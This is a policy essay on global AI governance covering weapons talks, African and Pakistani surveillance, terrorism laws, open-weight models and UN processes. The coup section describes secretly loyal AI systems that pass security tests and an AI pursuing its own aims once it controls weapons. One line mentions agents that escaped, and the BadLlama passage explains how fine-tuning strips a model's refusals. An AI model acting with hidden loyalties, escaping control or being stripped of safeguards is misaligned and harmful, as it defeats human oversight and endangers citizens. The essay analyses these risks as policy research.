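Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among those resisting binding rules. A Russian spokeswoman said it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*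 (2026).

On 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons, with experts reporting back in 2028. The conference's Swiss president said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. But Austria, Brazil and others softened their demands in the final hours of the talks because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*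 (2026).

The news reports do not name India or any Sahelian government among those that resisted. Nothing in them suggests that governments fighting insurgencies held the treaty back by withholding support. Those governments were on the larger side, which did not get most of what it wanted.

Some observers and former military officials want a process outside the convention, where no single state could block the others. Governments used such a process to agree on a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would carry moral weight but leave out several of the armies most likely to use them.

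Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most insurgents' drones, because people steer them. The Reuters report lists Sudan among the wars where autonomous weapons are causing alarm, but does not specify which side has them.

### Small arms

Small arms are an example of what governments with internal wars can win at the UN when they care about a subject for decades. The UN's category covers guns that one person can carry, heavier weapons that need a small crew, and their ammunition. Insurgents use these weapons most, and a UN summary of one First Committee debate records the view that they deserve at least as much attention as weapons of mass destruction.

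Colombia, Japan and South Africa have presented the main resolution on the illicit trade in small arms each year since 2001. For many years, Mali introduced another on behalf of West African governments, on helping states to curb the trade. This is much better evidence for the influence of internal threats than anything in the votes on AI, because Colombia and Mali led on these texts rather than just supporting them. However, Japan, which has no insurgency, started the process with a proposal in 1995.

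Governments adopted a programme of action on small arms in 2001, covering national laws, tracing weapons, and collecting them after wars. They meet every two years to review it. A training scheme takes 15 people from each of four regions. In June 2026 a new group of technical experts met under a chair from Sierra Leone. The group is due to agree recommendations in 2028 on topics including 3D-printed guns.

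From 2022 to 2025 the Assembly adopted the main resolution without a vote. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved it by 178 votes to 1, with the United States against. The UN's meeting record does not include a reason for the American vote. The number of co-sponsors had already fallen from 87 in 2022 to 76, so interest may have been fading before the United States objected.

The same day, the United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on home-made bombs, one of the main weapons that insurgents use against soldiers and civilians. The resolution passed by 176 votes to 1. A separate resolution on helping states with small arms passed without a vote, so the United States did not oppose everything on the subject.

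The programme of action has always been weakest on controlling supply. It is a political commitment and does not limit how many guns a factory may make. In 2001 African governments wanted it to restrict sales to armed groups. The United States refused, and the conference's Colombian president said publicly that one state's concerns had kept the clause out. African delegates reluctantly gave way to save the rest of the text.

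Twenty-five years later, JNIM and its Islamic State rival have grown stronger, partly because they have better access to weapons, as Adah found. The problem might have been worse without the programme, since governments have at least marked, traced and destroyed some guns. Insurgents also capture some of their weapons from the soldiers they defeat, which no export rule can prevent.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets binding rules for its members' arms sales. But Russia and the United States, two of the largest arms exporters, are not members, and in October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty.

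Governments that want UN action on drones could expect something similar. They would probably win a yearly resolution by a huge majority, along with training courses and a group of experts. The supply of drones would be harder to cut than the supply of guns, because farmers and film crews buy the same quadcopters as JNIM. China, where most of these quadcopters come from, already restricts exports of some drones and parts, but it can lift those limits without other governments' agreement.

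## Do measures against terrorist use of AI protect citizens or rulers?

Measures against terrorist use of AI could protect both citizens and rulers. But so far there is better evidence that surveillance bought in the name of counter-terrorism helps rulers watch their critics than that it reduces terrorism. Diplomats speak for governments, and a government may fear people who are no danger to anyone else, so its security priorities are a poor guide to what its citizens need.

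### Whose security?

State security is the survival of a country's territory and institutions. Regime security is the ability of those who govern to stay in power. The security of the population is people's safety from violence, including violence by their own police. All three are often damaged together. When JNIM takes a Malian town, the state loses territory, the junta loses authority and residents may be killed.

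The government's security and citizens' safety came into conflict in Kenya in June and July 2025, when young people protested against President William Ruto's government. The protests threatened the government but not the existence of the Kenyan state. Amnesty International counted at least 38 deaths in the July protests alone, according to The Standard's *Shade of terror*. Investigators said some suspects had attacked government buildings, so the police did have crimes to solve. But the crackdown that helped the government survive also made the streets more dangerous for citizens.

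Ayoob's definition of security could put these protesters and al-Shabaab in the same category, and so could a researcher who relies on official statements.

### What governments bought, and what it achieved

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems, mostly from Chinese companies. The figure comes from a March 2026 study by the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, which Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) summarises. The true total is probably higher, because governments often keep this spending secret. The table compares two of these countries with Pakistan, whose systems intercept communications and mostly do not depend on AI.

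| | Nigeria | Kenya | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Cameras with facial and number-plate recognition | "Smart city" cameras | Phone interception and a national internet firewall |
| Suppliers | ZTE and Hikvision (China), among others | Mostly Chinese companies | Companies from Germany, the UAE, China, the United States and France |
| Known spending | More than $470 million | $219 million | Unknown |
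| Legal limits | Inadequate, according to the study | Inadequate, according to the study | A warrant rule that the authorities often ignore |
| Measured effect on terrorism | None found | None found | Unknown |

Nigeria is the largest buyer of surveillance technology among the eleven countries. Onyeagoro (2026) reports in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* that the country's system was meant to serve the police, particularly in Lagos and Abuja. Boko Haram and ISWAP kill mostly in the rural north-east, hundreds of kilometres from either city. A camera in Abuja might help police catch a bomber there but cannot record a raid on a village near Lake Chad.

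The study's clearest cases of abuse come from other countries. Its co-editor Wairagala Wakabi, who runs a digital rights organisation in Uganda, said in an April 2026 interview, CIVICUS's *AI*, that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use these systems to identify protesters and opposition leaders, even after a protest has ended. The Huawei system in Kampala alone cost $126 million, according to The Observer's *Uganda President in the CCTV control room*. In Mozambique, cameras have reportedly gone up in areas where the opposition is strong.

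Wakabi also pointed out that Chinese state-linked banks finance many of the projects and that buyers then depend on foreign companies for maintenance and upgrades. Governments that ask for AI sovereignty at the African Union therefore give up some of that sovereignty when they buy police cameras.

Pakistan's phone-surveillance system lets the army and the country's main spy agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), enter a phone number and get that phone's location, calls and text messages. The system can spy on more than four million people at a time, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). In court, defence ministries and intelligence agencies denied that they could tap phones. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reports that the telecoms regulator then admitted under questioning that it had ordered phone companies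 to install the system.

In Kenya, activists told Amnesty International that they believed Safaricom, the largest phone company, had helped secret police units track protesters, some of whom later disappeared. Safaricom replied that it shares customer data only lawfully and that its systems are not designed to track a subscriber's live location. Amnesty's *Kenya* (2025) criticises both the company and the state for failing to investigate. The allegation is unproven, and ordinary phone records would be enough for such tracking without AI.

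The African study found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime of any kind. According to Nairametrics (2026), the cameras had been in place for five to ten years, but court records showed few prosecutions that relied on footage and no reduction in terrorism that researchers could attribute to surveillance. Court records would not include a plot that an intelligence agency secretly stopped, so this does not prove that the cameras are useless. But a government that had used the cameras to stop attacks would have good reason to publish at least some examples.

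Zambia and Senegal also bought the systems, although neither has a serious terrorist threat, so internal threats cannot fully explain the demand. Pressure from Beijing cannot fully explain it either, since DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) describes how African officials themselves sought out Chinese firms to build public security systems.

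### Does the technology cause repression?

A government that already represses its critics may be more likely to buy surveillance equipment, in which case the equipment changes little. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) tried to separate the equipment's effect from that of existing repression. It studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and estimated what would have happened in each country without a project by using data from countries that had not received one.

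In autocracies, Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment of people for what they wrote online. These effects did not appear in democracies. Autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive the technology, which suggests that the effects depend mostly on whether anyone can stop a government from misusing it, as courts, legislatures and journalists sometimes can.

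The result is an average, so it may not hold for every elected government, and the data end before most of the AI cameras arrived. The result also concerns repression, not terrorism. Carter and Carter mention that Cameroon announced a contract for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres in February 2017, during a crisis in its English-speaking regions. The crisis still became a separatist war.

### How a broad definition creates a power over opponents

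Resolution 1373 leaves each state to define terrorism. A narrow national law would cover, for example, killing civilians to frighten a population. A broader one would also cover damage to property, or speech that causes fear. Prosecutors could then use a law that parliament wrote for al-Shabaab against a protester who burns a police post. Terrorism charges may also allow special courts, longer detention and heavier sentences.

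Kenya's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2012 covers serious damage to property if the aim is to intimidate the public or put pressure on the government. It exempts protests that disrupt services, unless the protesters intend such damage. After the 2025 protests, prosecutors used the act against 75 people, according to The Real News Network. The activist Boniface Mwangi was first accused of facilitating terrorist acts, but after an outcry, prosecutors charged him only with unlawful possession of ammunition (Lin and Connor, 2025, *Kenya drops terror charges against activist Boniface Mwangi*).

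Eric Theuri, a former president of the Law Society of Kenya, told The Standard that ordinary criminal law already covers killing people and destroying property. Kenya could therefore prosecute violent protesters without calling them terrorists.

Pakistan has gone further and applied its law to journalism. In May 2023, supporters of the former prime minister Imran Khan rioted after his arrest and damaged military buildings. On 2 January 2026 an anti-terrorism court in Islamabad gave seven people, including journalists and YouTubers, two life sentences each over the riots. The prosecution accused them of "digital terrorism against state institutions", according to Dawn's *Islamabad ATC hands double life sentences to YouTuber Adil Raja, 6 others*. The court held that their online material spread "fear and unrest" (The Business Standard's *Pakistan court sentences journalists to life over Imran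 Khan protests*). The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) lists the case among Pakistan's attempts to criminalise journalists who live abroad.

None of this required AI, but a rule about AI could have similar effects. If governments agreed to require AI companies to detect terrorist propaganda and report the users who make it, the rule might expose someone in Niger who was translating Islamic State sermons. Under the Islamabad court's reasoning, the same rule could expose a commentator in Pakistan who used a chatbot to draft a video script. The guidelines on AI in counter-terrorism that African ministers requested in July 2026 will have this problem unless they specify whose definition of terrorism applies.

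### The governments' reply

Ministers can answer that their critics are not the ones losing people to terrorist attacks. In districts where insurgents kill informers, few residents dare to talk to the army, so an intercepted call may be the only warning of an attack. Youssouf, the African Union Commission's chair, told ministers that AI could also detect patterns of radicalisation on social media, according to ENA's *AU Highlights AI’s Transformative Potential for Peace, Security and Governance* (2025).

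They can also point out that richer states do the same. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) notes that British police scanned the faces of football fans at a Premier League match in October 2026. British law exempts intelligence agencies from many rules on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the campaign group Privacy International. The group's report *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) has sections on facial recognition in Britain and on spyware in Poland, Greece and the United States. European and North American companies supplied parts of Pakistan's system. A minister in Islamabad may reasonably ask why the same equipment is considered a security measure in London but repression in Pakistan.

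Much of this reply is right. Tony Roberts, who co-wrote the African study, accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists can be justified, but he objects to surveillance of everyone else. A police chief might answer that the police cannot know who the terrorists are before they start looking, and that a camera cannot recognise a suspect without scanning the people around him.

That is a good argument for having some cameras, but it doesn't justify rejecting warrants, limits on how long the police keep images, or an independent count of the attacks prevented. These safeguards would cost little compared with $470 million, and a government confident that its system saves lives would benefit from the count. Abuses in Britain or the United States show that rich countries need the same checks, and are no reason for Nigeria to go without them.

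### Could AI let a small group seize power?

Surveillance helps a ruler find opponents, but he still needs people to arrest them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that more advanced AI could remove that need. Seizing and holding power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and government officials. If AI systems could do their work, a handful of people, or even one, might take over a country, including an established democracy. Davidson discusses the argument at length in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview.

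They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company, or someone inside it, could build secretly loyal systems that would pass the army's security tests and later act for the plotter. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design, gaining power until nobody could resist them.

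| | Coups today | An AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Getting armed force | Plotters recruit officers, who bring their units | Plotters control machines that obey them |
| Secrecy | Anyone they approach may inform on them | Very few people need to know |
| Undecided soldiers | Plotters must convince them that the coup will win | They matter less, or there are none |
| Governing afterwards | Officials and police must go to work | AI does much of the work |
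| What can stop it | Refusal, rival units, strikes and crowds | Tests for hidden loyalties, several suppliers, shared control of AI |

Coups now often fail at the points shown in the middle rows of the table. If Singh is right that soldiers try to join the winning side, a plot collapses once enough of them doubt it will succeed. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into parliament and voted it down, partly because soldiers and police were slow to follow orders that machines built to obey would have carried out immediately.

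Rulers already guard against coups by counterbalancing, or dividing armed force among rival units so that no single commander can take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) concludes that dividing control of a state's AI systems in the same way works only if no one group can disable every means of recovering control. Ten separate drone units would offer little protection if the same company could update the software in all of them.

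### Why do governments that fear coups seldom mention this?

The African Union's texts on AI do not mention coups, and no major speech to the Security Council on AI raised the possibility that AI could replace soldiers. The simplest explanation is that the danger looks remote. A government that may soon fall has little reason to worry about robots it cannot buy. Mali's army is made up of human soldiers, and the last coup plotters in Niger were soldiers too.

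*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a police force and army of drones and robots that are completely loyal to him and put down any uprising. Some rulers may also like this idea, perhaps including General Tchiani, whose own soldiers tried to remove him in August 2026. Raising the subject at the UN could also invite rules on how presidents use AI against their own people. No government has given these reasons for not raising it, so they remain guesses.

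But even a selfish ruler should worry about secret loyalties, because an imported security system might obey its manufacturer or a foreign intelligence agency when he most needed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack could give an enemy control of an automated army, whereas other forms of warfare could only disable it. African ministers want suppliers' source code for the sake of sovereignty. If inspectors could also examine the trained parameters, they might find some hidden loyalties, which would benefit both citizens and rulers.

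### Objections to the argument

The most obvious objection is that drones need fuel or batteries, spare parts and repairs, as JNIM has found. Until machines can also do this work, a ruler needs mechanics and drivers who could refuse. This objection applies less to an AI company or a major power than to a poor state with an unreliable electricity supply.

Plotters would also face opponents with AI of their own. If an army, a parliament and several companies all had systems of similar ability, no group would have a decisive advantage, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to such systems. An AI system might also refuse to help the plotters. Or it might pursue its own aims once it controlled the weapons, which would defeat the plotters without making anyone else safer.

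Some scholars would object to the word "coup". Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt by insiders to remove the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that an AI system can contribute to such an attempt, but that its coordination alone does not make an event a coup. A president who uses loyal machines to cancel elections would not meet the definition either, because he is the executive. Citizens would lose their say in both cases, so the objection matters more for counting coups than for judging the danger.

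A weightier criticism is that democracies now fall more often to elected leaders who dismantle them step by step than to sudden coups. Hadshar has since told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual concentration of power could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure. The camera networks fit the gradual pattern better than robot armies do, because each purchase is legal or nearly so and no single one ends the opposition's chances of winning an election.

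### What do people in these countries fear from AI?

Public opinion differs from the views of both the ministers and their critics. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center polled adults in 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India but not Pakistan, Somalia or the Sahelian states. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI. Yet 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate it well, the highest share in the survey. Indian police have used facial recognition to arrest people on their way to protests, according to *The global net*.

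Many people also accept some surveillance in exchange for safety. When Afrobarometer, an African polling network, surveyed 34 countries between 2016 and 2018, about four in ten people said the government should be able to monitor private communications to stop plots. About six in ten accepted curfews and roadblocks when there was a threat. But most also said that people in their country often or always had to be careful about what they said on politics, so some may have been guarded in their answers.

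Civil society groups are much more worried about the state's use of AI. Wakabi says activists and journalists now avoid protests because cameras could identify them later. In Kenya, more than 20 human rights and legal groups jointly condemned the use of terrorism charges against protesters, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Dersso and Habu suggest building protections on the African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data that many member states have ratified.

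These groups hear mainly from people whom the state has harmed, and residents of a village that JNIM has burned might give a different answer. Neither Pew nor Afrobarometer asked people to choose between those dangers. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty that surveillance now keeps him from speaking to his family for months at a time. After he published a story on corruption, officials questioned the people he called.

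## Can governments with different fears agree on frontier AI safety?

Governments with different fears can agree on narrow measures against dangers almost all of them share. The most promising measures are reporting AI incidents and keeping AI from helping anyone make biological weapons. Governments agree much less about who may own and run powerful models. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI by only 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), even though the text was about development and left out military uses.

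### Where do their interests meet?

The table lists the benefits and drawbacks of five proposals for three kinds of government. A government can be more than one kind. Nigeria's government, for example, fears both insurgents and dependence on foreign technology. Few governments have taken a public position on all five proposals, so the entries are estimates of their interests.

| Proposal | Government that fears insurgents | Government that fears dependency | Leading AI power |
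|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warning of tools its enemies might use, if it has staff to act on it | Information that companies now keep to themselves | Warning of accidents abroad; exposes its own companies' failures |
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Protection from a rare, very deadly attack; no help against guns, bombs or drones | Little cost, unless the rule also blocks ordinary biology | Fits what its leading companies already plan for; hard to check on a rival |
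| Testing before release | Safer models, if testers cover its languages | Safer imports, but later, and foreigners decide what is safe | More public trust; delays, and outsiders close to secret models |
| Limits on open-weight models | Fewer tools for attackers, and fewer for its own forces | Loss of its best route to independence | Protects its lead, unless its companies compete by giving models away |
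| Slower pace of development | Time to prepare; no help against tools that already exist | Time to catch up, unless the rules also bind newcomers | Lower risk of a disaster; a rival might overtake it |

Incident reporting requires the least of each government. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives three examples of events officials might need to report quickly: an AI system that malfunctions, a stolen frontier model that non-state actors have let spread, and a hijacked system that attacks essential services in several countries. A government fighting insurgents would want to know about the stolen model, and any government could suffer the attack on essential services. But a channel between the United States and China would not help Niger's government unless someone passed the warning on.

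A ban on AI help with biological weapons could build on existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to make such weapons. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Governments could treat AI as one more way of getting these weapons, which is the kind of grafting Acharya describes. A government at war with JNIM would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban, but the ban would not stop the weekly attacks on its soldiers.

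Checking compliance would be harder. The convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. For AI, the obvious check is to test whether a model usefully helps someone trying to make a pathogen, so a serious ban would also need testing before release.

*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a 22-country declaration in September 2026 calling for mandatory testing of frontier models. The declaration also raised the possibility of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States, China and the United Kingdom, which have the most models to test, did not sign.

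The nuclear comparison may also put off some poorer governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. India and Pakistan never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement that left American and Chinese companies free to build while everyone else accepted inspections would meet the same complaint. More governments might join if it came with computing power, training or guaranteed use of the models that pass the tests.

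The effect of slowing frontier AI development depends on how governments write the rules. A cap on the largest training runs would bind a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and give everyone else time. Requiring every developer to have a licence would also burden a startup in Lagos. African ministers who want to build an AI industry could accept the cap but would have good reason to resist universal licences.

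### Should powerful models be free to download?

Open-weight models cause the sharpest conflict of interest in the table, because the same feature that gives poorer states independence also helps attackers.

Nigeria has used this freedom to build N-ATLaS, a language model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, which its government announced in September 2025. Its makers adapted Llama 3, whose weights the American company Meta had published. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, and they can run the result on machines in Nigeria and keep the data there. Users of closed models have less secure access. OpenAI blocked access to its services from China in July 2024 and could do the same to any other country.

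Open weights give a government only partial independence. Nigeria still needs foreign chips and reliable electricity. A government can keep using the models it already has, but it could fall behind because Meta has no duty to publish its next one. China's government has noticed the demand for open models. According to Mills, its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 calls for more open-source cooperation so that developing countries can use frontier AI and help write the rules for it. A country that accepts may come to depend on Chinese developers for updates instead of American ones.

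Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing harmful requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

How much an open model helps an armed group depends on what the group lacks. A free translator adds little for JNIM, but a model that could replace a team of virologists would add a great deal. A rule based on what a model can do therefore makes more sense than one that treats every open model alike.

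Developers may be able to remove some dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little general ability and resisted relearning the missing material, even when trained on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and larger models than these might be able to infer what their developers had left out.

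If the method also works on larger models, Nigeria could have a free model that writes good Hausa but lacks useful knowledge of pathogens. A health ministry would lose some help with virology, but that seems an acceptable trade-off. The method is much less suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and the engineers who repair flaws need the same skill to find them.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

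Recent cyberattacks provide some evidence about this dispute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models, and others had bought illegally resold access to AI models.

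Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many are thought to involve AI. Defenders also have less time. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Security Council in November that the median time between the discovery of a weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours.

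These attacks support some limits on open models, but not a general ban. Under a ban, attackers would still have had the resold accounts and the models they had already downloaded. The British agency also found that the attacks used familiar methods, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

That is less comforting for a ministry with two technicians and no budget for new software. For such a government, training and help with updates would probably prevent more break-ins than a treaty on model weights. African governments have asked for this kind of help, though usually in the name of development. None of these reports identifies the attackers as insurgents, so governments with weak computer security share this interest whether or not they are at war.

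The case for limits on open models would be stronger if one could break into well-defended networks by itself. Developers could then delay its release for a few months while defenders used the model to find and repair flaws. A delay would harm Nigeria much less than a ban, and an American or Chinese company might accept it more readily than a permanent limit.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first coalition on frontier AI was fairly broad. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union signed a declaration recognising "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse of AI and unintended problems of control, as Computer Weekly reported. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines, Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria. Of the eight states listed in the opening table as having the worst terrorism, only Nigeria took part. The British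 hosts chose whom to invite, so the absence of Mali or Somalia is not evidence of what those governments wanted.

Six months later, in Seoul, ministers tried to be more specific about the level of risk that companies should not exceed. Twenty-seven governments and the EU signed their statement, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, India and the Philippines signed again, but China and Brazil did not. Only ten countries and the EU, all of them rich, backed a separate declaration by leaders, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

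The next two summits moved towards access and growth. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the following summit in February 2026. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its New Delhi declaration.

The New Delhi declaration deals mostly with sharing the benefits of AI. It includes a voluntary charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely and plans to share tools and methods for making AI trustworthy. It sets no limit on what a company may build. India focused its own AI summit on development, although it has fought insurgents for decades and put terrorists' use of AI at the centre when it chaired the Counter-Terrorism Committee in 2022. This suggests that the Indian government, like the African Union, handles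 development and terrorists' use of AI in different forums.

A smaller group, the international network of AI safety institutes, does technical work. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

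Kenya is the network's only African member and the only one that is not rich. It also faces attacks by al-Shabaab, whose gunmen killed 67 people at a Nairobi shopping centre in 2013. But Kenya's most visible contribution has been to the network's tests of AI models in Swahili. That work could help a Kenyan bank as much as a counter-terrorism officer, and American or Japanese testers could not easily do it without East African colleagues. Because the network needs this skill, Kenya has better standing than it would as an observer.

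### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

Most countries did not belong to these smaller groups. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Mills links this figure to the pressure for a larger UN role.

In August 2025 the General Assembly responded by creating two bodies open to all. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes a yearly assessment. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year. The Assembly confined both to non-military uses, so they can discuss recruitment videos or a runaway AI agent, but an insurgent's armed drone is outside their remit or close to its limits.

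The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was 117 to 2. The Republic reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

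That vote is the best evidence that governments with different fears can support a common institution. The Panel gives countries without AI experts a free assessment and gives governments worried about extreme risks a respected body to speak about them, and nobody has to obey its findings. By September it had also shown that it could work quickly, with its account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped. But more than 70 member states did not take part in the vote, so support was less widespread than it looks from the 117 to 2 result.

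The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, so governments do not have to agree on every sentence. A meeting can therefore finish without deadlock, but governments can disagree afterwards about what it concluded, as they did in November 2026.

### The American and Chinese arrangement

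The United States and China have made the most progress on AI incidents. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first such talks between the two governments since May 2024. In September, the two governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation contrasts this deal with coalitions of like-minded states and with the UN's slower work among all its members.

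Unofficial meetings had prepared the ground. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Their work led to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors.

The US and Chinese governments both worry about non-governmental actors getting hold of advanced models, according to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an automated news summary. A Nigerien general who fears JNIM also worries about a non-governmental group, but he may not be a natural ally. The Americans and Chinese were discussing hackers with advanced models, while JNIM gets most of its technology from ordinary drone shops.

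The arrangement could even divide the major powers from poorer governments. A simple way to keep advanced models from non-governmental actors is to stop publishing the models' weights, but this would also keep the models from Nigeria's engineers. China's promotion of open-source AI makes such a restriction less likely for now. If Chinese leaders came to fear misuse more than they valued influence abroad, they might stop publishing weights, and governments that rely on Chinese models would have little say in the decision.

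The United States and China will also accept only so much from each other. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development while placing only "modest constraints" on American capabilities, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. No Chinese government is likely to sign such an agreement. An agreement to warn each other about AI incidents avoids this problem because neither side would have to slow its development. Third countries would also benefit if a warning prevented panic or retaliation against the wrong party, much as the world benefited from the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

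### Why did 57 governments vote against a text on access?

In 2024, governments could still reach consensus on access to AI. The United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI that March, with China among its 123 co-sponsors. In July, China led one on closing the gap in AI access between rich and poor countries. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

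Russia's November 2026 draft resolution in the Second Committee asked for much of what China's had. It called for technology transfer, linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and a central role for the UN in coordinating the discussion, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The draft was meant to sum up the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that it had 13 paragraphs, excluded military uses, and was co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

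The opponents objected mainly to procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mostly procedural. The United States disliked that the draft favored particular technologies, and Russia's delegate acknowledged that others had criticized the draft for focusing too much on open-source AI. Russia had removed the most contentious passages, but this did not win over the critics.

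After the vote, the Russian delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different explanation. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported his view that Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions, above all on sharing technology and development aid. Sputnik is owned by the Russian state, so this is Russia's side of the argument. It may still be partly true, since a government that doesn't want to pay for technology transfer has a reason to talk about procedure instead.

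Rich countries' opposition does not explain why so many poorer ones did not support the text. EconoTimes reports that the UN's press release gives 47 abstentions, while Russia's mission counted 42. The 79 yes votes came from well under half of the UN's 193 members. Two of them were from Russia and Belarus, which are not in the Group of 77. Even if all the others came from the group, which has more than 130 members, more than 50 of its members did not support a text written in their name.

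Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Global Dialogue, EconoTimes reported. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Both governments wanted existing institutions to work, and neither joined Russia's dispute with the West.

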